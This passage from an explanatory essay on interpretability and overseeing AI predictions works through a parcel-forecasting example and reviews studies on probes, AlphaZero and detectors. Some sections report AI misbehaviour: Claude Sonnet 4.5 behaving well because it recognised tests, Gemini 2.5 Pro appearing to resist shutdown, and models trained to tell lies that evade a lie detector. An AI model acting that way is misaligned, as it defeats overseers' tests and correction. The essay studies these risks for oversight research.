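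It does so by searching for a piece of guidance, z, that people can use to label pictures. One candidate might describe a husky as a big, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, with similar entries for other breeds. The search looks for the z with the highest score:

score(z) = log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

P(z) is how probable people find the guidance, z, before they see any labelled pictures. P(y | x, z) is the probability a person would assign to the correct label, y, for a picture, x, if they took z as true. The sum runs over all the labelled pictures in D. By Bayes' rule, the guidance with the highest score is the one a person would find most probable if they had time to study all of D.

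Suppose D has 100 pictures, and people must judge whether each one shows a husky. With either rule, they give the correct answer a probability of 95%. Without guidance, they can only guess. The table uses natural logarithms, and scores closer to zero are better.

| Guidance | Prior plausibility | log P(z) | Sum over 100 pictures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Certain, since it claims nothing | 0 | −69.3 | −69.3 |
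| Huskies look like wolves | 1 in 100 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.7 |
| Huskies have white pixels below them | 1 in 1,000,000 | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |

Both rules are far better than nothing, and the labelled pictures do not distinguish between them, so people's prior sense of plausibility decides. It decides only when the rules fit the data almost equally well, because the prior enters the score once, while every labelled picture adds to the sum. If the rule about white pixels let people assign the correct answer a probability of 99% instead of 95%, it would overtake the sensible rule after about 220 pictures.

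People can't test every candidate z on every picture, so they judge a sample of cases, and models learn to imitate their judgements. The search then uses these models to judge candidates. As it reaches new candidates, people judge some of those too, to keep the models accurate. People would probably compare two candidates at a time, because most find that easier than naming a probability.

Once the search has found the best guidance, z*, people use it to label a random sample of pictures from D′. A final model learns to copy their labels and then labels the remaining pictures. These are the same kind of picture it was trained on, because people have already handled the change from snow to grass. The human simulator in the SmartVault failed because it copied what people would say, but the people copied here use z* when they label.

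Random sampling keeps the average error low but does not rule out rare disasters. A model that learned from N human answers and then gave 10N of its own could include one terrible answer among them, and training would probably never reveal the tendency. Christiano accepts this and would use other methods against rare failures. On its own, the scheme is therefore better suited to predictions where a single error does little harm, such as those about parcels, than to predictions about tumours.

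### Why people's predictions decide the score

A simpler plan would be to train a model to give a prediction and an explanation together, rewarding correct predictions and penalising explanations that sound wrong. Barnes points out that nothing in this plan ties the explanation to the reasoning behind the prediction. Suppose the parcel model forecasts "late" because of late scans, but gives snow on the northern route as the reason. The forecast is right and the explanation is plausible, so the model earns full reward. A planner who learned from the explanation would expect delays whenever it snowed and miss the delays that late scans predict.

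In imitative generalisation, people use the explanation, z, to make the predictions. If z contained only the remark about snow, they would forecast last year's parcels badly, and its score would fall. The z with the best score therefore contains information that helps people forecast. For the same reason, it gives some indication of how well they will forecast new cases, which an explanation that merely accompanies a forecast may not do.

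This test covers only the labelled cases. Guidance that worked on every past parcel but misled people about future ones would lose points only if people found it implausible. When Barnes published her account, one critic objected that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even simple claims, which is the main reason they need science. She replied that no better judgement is available than that of a person with good assistance, and that people who trusted a network's sense of plausibility more than their own could choose to adopt it. That is reasonable, but the search will try many candidates and favour any that people find more convincing than they should. A reviewer who is too easily convinced by forecasts that mention the weather would also be too easily convinced by guidance that mentions it.

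### Finding a form for the guidance

The scheme needs a z that can hold what a network has learned and that people can still use. Christiano began with a few pages of text. For forecasting, the pages might contain simple models for extending trends, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. An estimate could be a range, such as "each infected person infects between two and three others". The person reading the pages would only have to consider one case at a time.

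People working from a few pages cannot predict as well as a large network. Christiano admitted that their forecasts would not even match those of someone who had spent years practising on D. He therefore considered a z as large as a library, with AI assistants that argue about each case and quote the relevant passages. About a year later he was less hopeful that another model could store such a library in compressed form. A network's weights are already a condensed record of its training data, so he expected a z that predicts as well as the network to be about as large as the weights and to look a lot like them.

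Text is also poorly suited to explaining low-level vision. Barnes gives the example of a blind person labelling photographs. Written guidance would have to explain how to calculate where the edges are, pixel by pixel. The task would become manageable if the person could instead run parts of a network that detect floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats. So z could be a network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 responds to dogs' ears". People would read the notes and leave the low-level vision to the network.

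The notes might be wrong. Someone could label the snow detector "husky", and everyone who trusted the label would still get the pictures in D right. Barnes relies on the connections to expose the mistake. If a supposed husky detector becomes active whenever there is snow, with no contribution from ears, tail or coat, a person can see that the label is probably wrong. This works when the parts have familiar names, but someone checking a part whose inputs were also unfamiliar would have much less evidence to judge its label by.

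Even if a network were perfectly labelled, people would still have to judge P(z) for the whole of it. *Learning the smooth prior* (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022) explains why this is hard. In an example small enough for a person to work out, four slightly different sentences say that huskies resemble wolves, and each is 90% likely to be true. If one is true, the others almost certainly are too, so the chance that all four are true is still about 90%. Adding the unrelated claim that tomatoes are usually red, also at 90%, lowers the chance that all five are true to about 81%.

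But a network could generate a long series of sentences that moves from huskies to tomatoes in tiny steps, each sentence almost repeating the one before. The subject changes at no particular point, so nobody can say how many separate claims the series makes, and the chance that the whole series is true depends heavily on that number. If a claim is 99% certain, a thousand rewordings of it are together about 99% certain, but a thousand independent claims that are each 99% certain are all true only about four times in 100,000.

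Irving hopes that people could judge small groups of statements and that some procedure could combine the answers. The combination cannot be exact in general. One example uses two fair coins and the statements "the first coin lands heads", "the second coin lands heads" and "the coins match". Any two of them are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the third statement is instead "the coins differ", any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. Someone who checked only pairs could not tell whether all three statements can be true together.

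Distant parts of z could also contradict each other. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and that a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it responds weakly. Guidance could recommend stimulus in one chapter and a higher minimum wage in another, and people who read one chapter at a time would approve of both.

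Irving later made the more general point that some of what a network has learned is statistical, and he does not see how anyone could convey that to people without simplifying it. People who use the simplified version will then miss some of what the network has learned. He sees two ways to stay safe. Either the loss from simplifying is smaller than the available margin for error, or a method for eliciting latent knowledge works well enough that people can restrict the model to acting on knowledge they can read.

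A low-stakes, repeatable setting makes the first of these easier to achieve and to check. If the parcel network is right 90% of the time and planners using its guidance are right 87% of the time, the company makes 300 extra mistakes a week. It can count them and decide whether understanding its forecasts is worth that many mistakes.

### How readable the parts are

Both microscope AI and an annotated network depend on people being able to understand a network's parts. Olah is unusually optimistic about this. He compares thorough interpretability to turning a compiled program back into source code. The result might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but he expects that people could follow it if they were willing to examine every neuron.

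He also has a theory of how readability changes as models improve. Very simple models, such as linear regressions, are easy to read. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts clearly. Stronger models have clearer concepts, which is his explanation for why the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. Past human level, he expects concepts to stay clear but become less like human ones, making models harder to read again. Hubinger thinks this last decline may happen because the person reading the model is unaided, and that people with AI assistance might keep up.

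For several years most researchers thought that a typical neuron mixes several unrelated concepts, so they trained SAEs to separate the concepts. Nick Cammarata, who coined the term "microscope AI" and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if people treat a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) adds that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

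Anthropic's finding is the weaker of the two, since a neuron could still do different jobs on different inputs. If both findings hold across models, people could annotate the network itself instead of an SAE's dictionary, which only approximates it. But if 10% of the neurons in a million-neuron model had no main job, people would still have 100,000 neurons to explain. Even a neuron with one job may do something that people have no word for.

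AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger at chess than any person by playing against itself. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that they could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. A network can apparently learn human concepts without being taught them, because the concepts are useful.

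Those concepts may be easiest to find early in the computation. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained probes for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). In the early layers, their best probes were right about 80–85% of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

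Probes trained on ordinary chess also did worse on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row. Their accuracy on knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers represent the game in an alien way. Another explanation is that once the network has used a concept such as control of the centre to choose a move, the last layers can drop it. The study also compared layers within one network, so it does not test Olah's prediction about stronger and weaker networks. It does suggest that the best place to start looking for familiar concepts is near the input, and that the layers closest to the decision will be harder to annotate.

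### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

The most direct test of whether people can learn something new from a network's internals also comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lacked and taught those concepts to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero combines a network with a search that tries out sequences of moves. For a given position, the researchers compared the sequence that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones that it had considered. They looked for a direction in the activations, v, that separated the two at every step:

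minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·h⁺[t] ≥ v·h⁻[t] for every step t

Here h⁺[t] and h⁻[t] are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the inferior sequence, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v. Keeping this sum small makes most of the entries zero, as in an SAE. The researchers treated each direction v as a possible concept. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something.

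To find difficult ideas, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. Most of the resulting directions were of no use for teaching, so they filtered them in two steps. First, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same moves as the final one, trained it on positions that illustrated a concept, and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they kept only the directions they could rebuild more accurately from activation patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

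*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, thanks the four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each studied three or four concepts in three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

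| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then withdrew it to that same square. The pawn move weakened the defence around the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could later give up its queen for a lasting advantage. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

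Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this looks too small, because with those rises and falls it would have to be at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts. The gain would still be unlikely to come from chance alone.

The cause of the gain is less certain because the experiment had no control group, such as grandmasters who had studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level already search for surprising ideas. They did run a controlled comparison on their machine students, which improved much more after training on a concept's positions than after training on random positions from AlphaZero's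 games. A similar comparison with people would have needed more grandmasters or more of their time.

The players in this study learned from worked examples rather than from text or an annotated network. The concepts had no names, and the researchers found it hard to describe in words what the examples had in common. Examples may therefore teach skilled people things that nobody can write down, but they don't do so reliably. Schut and colleagues noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. On one concept, valuing space above material, a player found the right move before the lesson but missed another afterwards.

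The study also shows how much accuracy people would lose by predicting for themselves. After their lessons, some of the best players in the world agreed with AlphaZero on fewer than half of the new puzzles, so anyone who only wanted the best move would still use AlphaZero.

### Fragment length in a blood test for Alzheimer's

In one case from medicine, people took an idea from a network and then made predictions without the network. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) examined Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters that another company, Prima Mente, had trained on human DNA. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. It had trained a classifier on samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

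Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation (small chemical tags on DNA), so Goodfire expected the model to rely on methylation. Probes showed that the model's last layer represented both a DNA fragment's methylation and its length. To find out which mattered for the diagnosis, Goodfire trained an SAE and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

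Goodfire then built a predictor that did not use the large model. It calculated seven simple measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It selected useful measures in each of 100 random resamples of the training data and kept the 11 that were selected at least 90 times. A logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability, used those 11 to predict who had the disease. For comparison, Goodfire applied the same procedure to two older types of marker, methylation and estimates of which kinds of cell the fragments came from. The test group was 25 people from a separate study.

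| Markers used | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

These figures are rough because they come from only 25 people. The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, which is reasonable evidence that length carried some information about the disease in this group. But the interval runs from barely useful to nearly perfect, so it gives little idea of how good a test would be. It also overlaps widely with the intervals for the older markers, so the intervals alone do not establish that length is better. The rise from 0.78 to 0.84 when Goodfire combined all three types could easily be chance.

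Goodfire notes that fragment length might reflect the disease or some difference in how the clinics collected the blood, and a larger sample would not settle which. The test group came from a study that used different methods of diagnosis and may have handled samples differently, so an accident of collection is less likely but still possible. The classifier with all three marker types also failed to detect Parkinson's disease, with an AUROC of 0.51, so it was probably not detecting general damage to the brain.

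Goodfire presents the result as a way to choose which hypotheses to test first, and the evidence supports that modest claim. Cancer researchers were already using fragment length for early detection, so somebody might have tried it on Alzheimer's without examining a model's internals. Examining them moved fragment length to the top of a long list of hypotheses. It also produced guidance that people can use, since a doctor can inspect 11 measurements and ask a biologist whether they make sense.

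The parcel company could test such a rule much faster. If 1,000 of a week's 10,000 parcels arrived late, that week's data would be enough to estimate an AUROC of 0.78 to within about 0.02. But a company with so many outcomes can also measure its large model's accuracy directly, so it needs a readable rule less than a doctor does. The rule would be most useful when conditions changed. A planner who knew that late scans mattered only as a sign of missing drivers would stop relying on them if the depot's scanners broke down.

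## The case for using internal signals only as warnings

A parcel company could benefit from its model's internals without anyone understanding them. On this view, overseers only need an easily computed signal of which predictions to check, such as the score of a probe that predicts errors. They don't need to share the model's knowledge or learn from it.

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible. They list error detection from a model's internal states as one basis for decisions about the model's output, such as when to trust it and when to pass the case to someone else. They also ask researchers to compare their tools with ordinary methods such as prompting, because comparing interpretability tools only with one another is "grading on a curve".

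Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind came to a similar position after years of work aimed at reverse-engineering whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), they write that this goal still feels far out of reach, and that the field's useful results have come from very incomplete understanding. One of their examples is Anthropic's safety testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in 0% of the tests, largely because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without fully understanding how the model recognised a test. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda now thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

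Nanda's team also recommends trying the simplest method first. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down, the team read its written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions had caused the behavior. Clearer instructions solved the problem without any analysis of activations. The team had also expected probes built on SAE features to work better on new kinds of data than plain probes, but they mostly did not. By the same logic, someone who only wants warnings should start with the model's stated confidence and add a plain probe if it helps.

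Neither group thinks that warnings are all interpretability can offer. Nanda and colleagues still value SAEs for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, which an error probe cannot do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticizes the pragmatic approach, arguing in part that researchers who require a method to beat black-box aids will keep whatever raises the score, even if it teaches them nothing about the model. A parcel company can accept a probe like that, as long as somebody notices when it stops working.

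### From past outcomes to a list of checks

The company could build its warning system in six steps.

1. **Collect forecasts with known outcomes.** For each one, save the activations, the model's stated confidence and whether the forecast was right. Ten weeks give 100,000 forecasts, of which about 10,000 are wrong.
2. **Train a probe to predict error.** The engineer fits it to the first eight weeks. A model has thousands of activations, and some will match the errors by chance, so the training should penalise large weights. Stated confidence goes in as another input, so that the probe learns what the activations add to it.
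3. **Calibrate the score on held-out cases.** In the ninth week, perhaps only 35% of forecasts that score around 0.6 turn out wrong. A common correction is isotonic regression, which *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) applies to models' stated confidence. It replaces each score with the error rate among cases with similar scores, and never reverses the order of two scores.
4. **Set the threshold by the review budget.** With 500 checks for 10,000 forecasts, the company flags the top 5%. It uses the tenth week to count how many errors that would have caught.
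5. **Send the flagged forecasts to the reviewer.** The calibrated score gives the reviewer some idea of what to expect, such as "about half of the forecasts like this one are wrong".
6. **Retrain as outcomes arrive.** New depots open and routes change, so the engineer regularly refits the probe to recent weeks.

The company can pick the 500 most suspect forecasts from the probe's ranking alone, but calibration helps it notice when the probe is failing. If the calibrated scores of the 500 add up to 260, about 260 of those forecasts should be wrong. Chance alone would seldom change that count by more than about 25, so a week with only 180 errors would be a reason to investigate.

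This approach depends on making similar forecasts many times. The company trusts the probe because of its record on thousands of them, which takes the place of an explanation. A one-off prediction would have no past errors to train the probe on and no way to find out what a score of 0.6 meant. Low stakes matter too, because the company must accept every error the probe misses.

Acting on the warnings can make the records misleading, because rerouting a parcel hides whether it would have arrived on time on its original route. If the reviewer moves a flagged parcel to a faster route and it arrives on time, the records show a correct forecast of "on time". A probe retrained on those records would learn that such parcels are safe and stop flagging them. The company could prevent this by leaving a few randomly chosen flagged parcels on their original routes and giving them extra weight in retraining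 to stand in for the parcels that the reviewer moved.

### Sixty errors, not 260

Suppose the company tries three ways of choosing the week's 500 checks, with these results.

| How the company chooses | Errors found | Checks that find an error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 10% |
| Lowest stated confidence | 200 | 40% |
| Stated confidence and probe together | 260 | 52% |

Using the model's internals lets the company find 60 more errors a week, since it could have found 200 of the 260 just by asking the model how sure it was. Crediting the probe with all 260, or with the 210 more than random choice would find, would overstate its contribution. Testing the probe alone would not measure that contribution either. If it found 220 errors without the stated confidence, it would look slightly better than confidence, but stated confidence would also find most of those errors.

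The company can also express the gain in working time. Suppose that after the 500 least confident forecasts, 30% of the next few hundred are wrong. Without the probe, the reviewer would need 200 more checks to find 60 more errors. If a check takes five minutes, the probe saves about 17 hours a week, which the company can compare with the cost of running and maintaining it. If the reviewer recognised only half of the errors, the probe would lead to 30 more corrected forecasts a week instead of 60.

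If the true outcomes never arrived, the company would also need its 100 random checks a week to measure the overall error rate. Those checks would find only about ten errors, and they would take the place of checks on flagged forecasts that might contain 40. The company would therefore miss about 30 more errors a week, half of the extra errors the probe had helped it catch.

### What probes add to the evidence in the outputs

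Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, made this kind of comparison with two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They first trained a classifier to predict errors from evidence outside the activations. This included the text of the question and answer, the probabilities of the model's tokens, and the agreement between repeated answers. Then they added a probe's score and measured the change:

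gain = AUROC(outputs and activations) − AUROC(outputs alone)

| Task | Gain for Qwen | Gain for Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the codes of known attack techniques and software weaknesses | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity | 0.029 | 0.060 |

All four gains were larger than chance would explain, but the probe added least on code recall, the task where it did best alone, because most errors could already be detected from the outputs. For Qwen, a classifier given only the codes the model had named reached an AUROC of 0.98. The gain also depends on how much the output classifier reads. When it read Llama's full response as well as the chosen option, the multiple-choice gain fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

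In a smaller study, *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) gave Qwen physics problems that contained an irrelevant number, such as the laboratory's floor area in a question about kinetic energy. On half of the problems, changing that number sharply lowered the model's confidence in the right answer. A probe predicted which problems these were with an AUROC of 0.760. A simple classifier based on how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next tokens scored 0.727, but 135 problems were too few to show which was better. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the stable problems, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive ones and the simple classifier missed 64%. That difference may also be due to chance, but miss rates matter more than AUROC to a reviewer who can check only a few predictions.

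Probes have done much better at detecting invented facts in long answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) asked models for detailed answers, then had another model search the web and mark each name, date and citation as supported or not. They trained linear probes on these labels, as well as LoRA probes, which also make small adjustments to the model itself. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. The first column of scores is for the best of three measures of the model's uncertainty.

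| Test | Best uncertainty measure | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (new domain) | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (new domain) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The results on medicine and mathematics are encouraging because the probes had no training on either. But the researchers compared the probes with one uncertainty measure at a time, rather than with a classifier trained on all the outputs together, so the probes' margins probably overstate what activations add. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, one of the uncertainty measures slightly outperformed the linear probe on both trivia and mathematics.

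Some of the signal may also have little to do with the model that wrote the answer. Obeso and colleagues ran one model's probe on text written by another, and the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. The probe may therefore be detecting claims that any model trained on enough text would rate as doubtful. A company that only wants warnings can still use it, but might get similar help by asking a second model to read the answer.

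Even these probes would flag too many forecasts for a reviewer to check. On long answers, the LoRA probes caught about 70% of invented facts but also flagged 10% of correct ones. If a parcel probe did as well, it would flag 700 of the week's 1,000 wrong forecasts and 900 of the 9,000 right ones. The reviewer would then have 1,600 forecasts to check, more than three times the budget.

Letting the probe act without a reviewer would be worse. Obeso and colleagues made the model refuse to answer whenever the probe's score was too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but cutting invented facts by a meaningful amount also meant losing about half of the correct answers. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could detect invented content, but steering the activations did not correct it. Both results favour sending doubtful cases to a person, who can approve the good ones.

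### Where the signal fades

A probe trained on one kind of prediction may fail on another. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used 50 labelled questions to find a direction in the activations that separated correct answers from incorrect ones. It detected errors with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the probability the model assigned to its answer. A direction found on science questions also worked on related school subjects, but failed on questions that tempt people to repeat popular misconceptions. The paper's new title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, suggests more caution about what activations add.

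Mishra and colleagues had a similar problem. Their probe scored 0.750 on areas of physics they had left out of its training, but scores that high were common when they shuffled the labels at random, so the result is not evidence that the probe works in new areas. A parcel company that started forecasting customs delays would have to collect outcomes for those forecasts before relying on its old probe.

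Long reasoning can also weaken the signal. Researchers can train a probe to predict, before a model starts answering, whether the answer will be right. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), such a linear probe had an AUROC of only 0.64 when the open model GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length. A small neural network using the same activations reached 0.76, so they still contained some information that a linear probe could not use.

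*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports the worst results for probes. Linear probes scored between 0.54 and 0.57 at detecting invented content token by token, while 33 measurements that did not use activations scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Combining the two gave 0.75 to 0.79, which was worse than leaving the activations out. The paper concludes that a model does not know when it is making things up, which is too strong given how well Obeso and colleagues' probes worked on names and dates. But adding a probe may make the results worse, so a company should compare the lists of 500 with and without the probe on weeks it has not used for training.

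### Using the signal as a reward

A company with a probe that predicts errors may want to train the forecaster to lower the probe's score. The forecaster could do this by making fewer errors, or by making errors that the probe misses. In the second case, the warnings would become rarer while the parcels kept arriving late. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* generalises Christiano's worry about hidden thoughts into the concern that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

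A warning can also become a training signal without anyone intending it. Cundy and Gleave (2025) point out in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that this happens as soon as the people who label training data can see the probe's alarms. A labeller who checks flagged answers more closely will reject more of the bad ones but keep approving bad answers that raise no alarm, and the model then learns from those labels. The parcel company can avoid this by training on arrival times instead of the reviewer's opinions.

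Cundy and Gleave tested the effect with 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one that contradicted information the model had been given. They trained a lie detector on the activations for 5% of the pairs. Simulated labellers then chose between the answers in each remaining pair. They preferred the lie about 73% of the time when the detector missed it, but usually preferred the truth when the detector caught the lie. Cundy and Gleave then trained models on these choices, so a model could best satisfy the labellers by telling lies that the detector missed.

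Models became mostly honest under some conditions:

- The detector caught more than 90% of the lies.
- The model learned from a fixed set of answers instead of trying out its own and seeing which ones scored well. With this kind of training, fewer than 25% of its answers were deceptive at realistic levels of detector accuracy.
- The training strongly penalised the model for moving away from an honest starting point.

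These conditions can compensate for one another. A strong enough penalty kept models honest even with a detector that caught only about 70% of lies. Under unfavourable conditions, training could produce a model that mostly gave deceptive answers and escaped the detector. The experiment used one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. Still, the parcel probe's 500 flags catch only 26% of the week's errors, far below the 90% mark. The company would be unwise to use those flags to decide which forecasts to reward.

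### Goodfire's experiment with invented facts

Goodfire, the company behind the Alzheimer's study, did use probes as rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) worked with Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model that often invents details in long answers. A stronger model with web search labelled Gemma's claims, and the researchers used the labels to train probes. One pair of probes found factual claims and flagged those that were probably false. Gemma then had to keep, withdraw or correct each flagged claim. Another pair of probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring ones more common.

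The whole system produced 58% fewer invented facts than the original model. The researchers divide this into three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model invented less to begin with | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text made the rest of the answer more careful | 35 |
| The corrections fixed individual errors | 13 |

Only ten of the 58 points remain when the trained model runs without the probes. The original model achieved a reduction of about 31% when the probes flagged its claims and its corrections went into the text. Using the probes only as warnings, and not as a reward in training, would therefore have provided roughly half the benefit.

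The trained model made about as many claims as before, roughly 63 per answer, so it had not simply learned to say less. Scoring the corrections with probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using a stronger model with web search. However, the researchers graded the final answers with much the same tools that had labelled the training data. They checked some of the grades by hand, but mistakes shared by both stages could still make the results look better than they were.

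The flagging probes kept working after training. About 85% of their flags on the trained model were correct, and they caught 56% of its invented facts. Two features of the design probably helped. First, the training never rewarded Gemma for avoiding a flag. Second, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Because they did not read the trained model's own activations, Gemma could raise its reward only by changing what it wrote.

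The model could still have learned to write words that misled the frozen copy. Prasad and colleagues accept that this might happen with more training, and Goodfire calls the result a first data point. A student project at Stanford had a less hopeful result. In *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a very small model on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded it for correct answers. The AUROC of a probe that predicted correctness from the model's activations rose from 0.91 to 0.98. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. One small project is weak evidence, but it suggests that the parcel company should train the forecaster on outcomes and use the probe only to choose what to check.

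### Keeping a readout for checking only

Some researchers would go further and keep interpretability out of training altogether, because training a model to satisfy a readout could make a good result on that readout unreliable as evidence about the model. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Nanda calls this the strongest concern about training on model internals, but he doesn't think it justifies a ban on research. Developers already train models on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat activations differently. He also doubts that interpretability is a reliable test yet, since he knows of no lie detector that he trusts.

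Nanda is more worried about one version of the practice, in which developers use a probe's score as a training reward and keep retraining the probe as the model changes. Each new probe finds whatever signal is left, and training then pushes the model to remove that too. He fears that the model would eventually become hard to probe. If developers use a fixed probe, they can probably train a new one afterwards. The parcel company's regular retraining doesn't carry this risk, because the forecaster isn't rewarded for a low score.

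Readers who replied to Nanda insisted on a detector that plays no part in training. They argued that if a model stops showing signs of bad behaviour on a readout used in its training, it may only have learned to hide them. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that training might break a linear probe without affecting other readouts. Nobody knows how often that would happen. The UK AI Security Institute's *Interpretability* agenda lists as an open problem how lie detectors weaken when models are trained against them, either deliberately or because developers let a detector's judgements leak into the labels. Cundy and Gleave recommend extra monitoring with tools that had no influence on the labels.

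The parcel company already has such a check in its arrival times. If the probe's warnings become rarer but late parcels don't, the company will find out within days. An organisation that never learns the outcomes would need a second readout, kept away from training and from anyone who labels training data. Agreement between the two readouts would be only moderately reassuring because both depend on the same activations, so a change that stops one from detecting an error may also stop the other.

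## The case that outcomes and questioning are enough

If arrival times can show the parcel company that its probe has stopped working, the company may not need the probe. On this view, people can oversee predictions in a low-stakes, repeatable setting by scoring them against outcomes, retraining the model on the scores and asking it questions. Reading the model's activations would add cost and could make reviewers more confident than they should be.

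Training the parcel model on a reviewer's approval could teach it to ignore the late scans at an understaffed depot. If the company trains it on arrival times instead, predicting "late" scores better, so training pushes the model to use those scans. The same holds for any other information in the model that would make its forecasts more accurate. On this argument, a company that wants only accurate forecasts should gain little from looking inside the model, except for information that training hasn't yet taught it to use.

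That delay also limits how many errors the company could prevent by inspecting the model's internals. Suppose the shortage of drivers spoils 240 forecasts a week, and the company needs two weeks to collect outcomes and retrain. The fault then causes 480 wrong forecasts. An engineer who found it in the activations on the first morning would prevent at most those 480, and would have to start again for the next fault. (The regret bounds describe the same process for simpler learners.) Many companies couldn't inspect the model anyway. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*, customers who rent a commercial model often have no access to its internals, but anyone can ask it how sure it is.

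### Doubts about explanations

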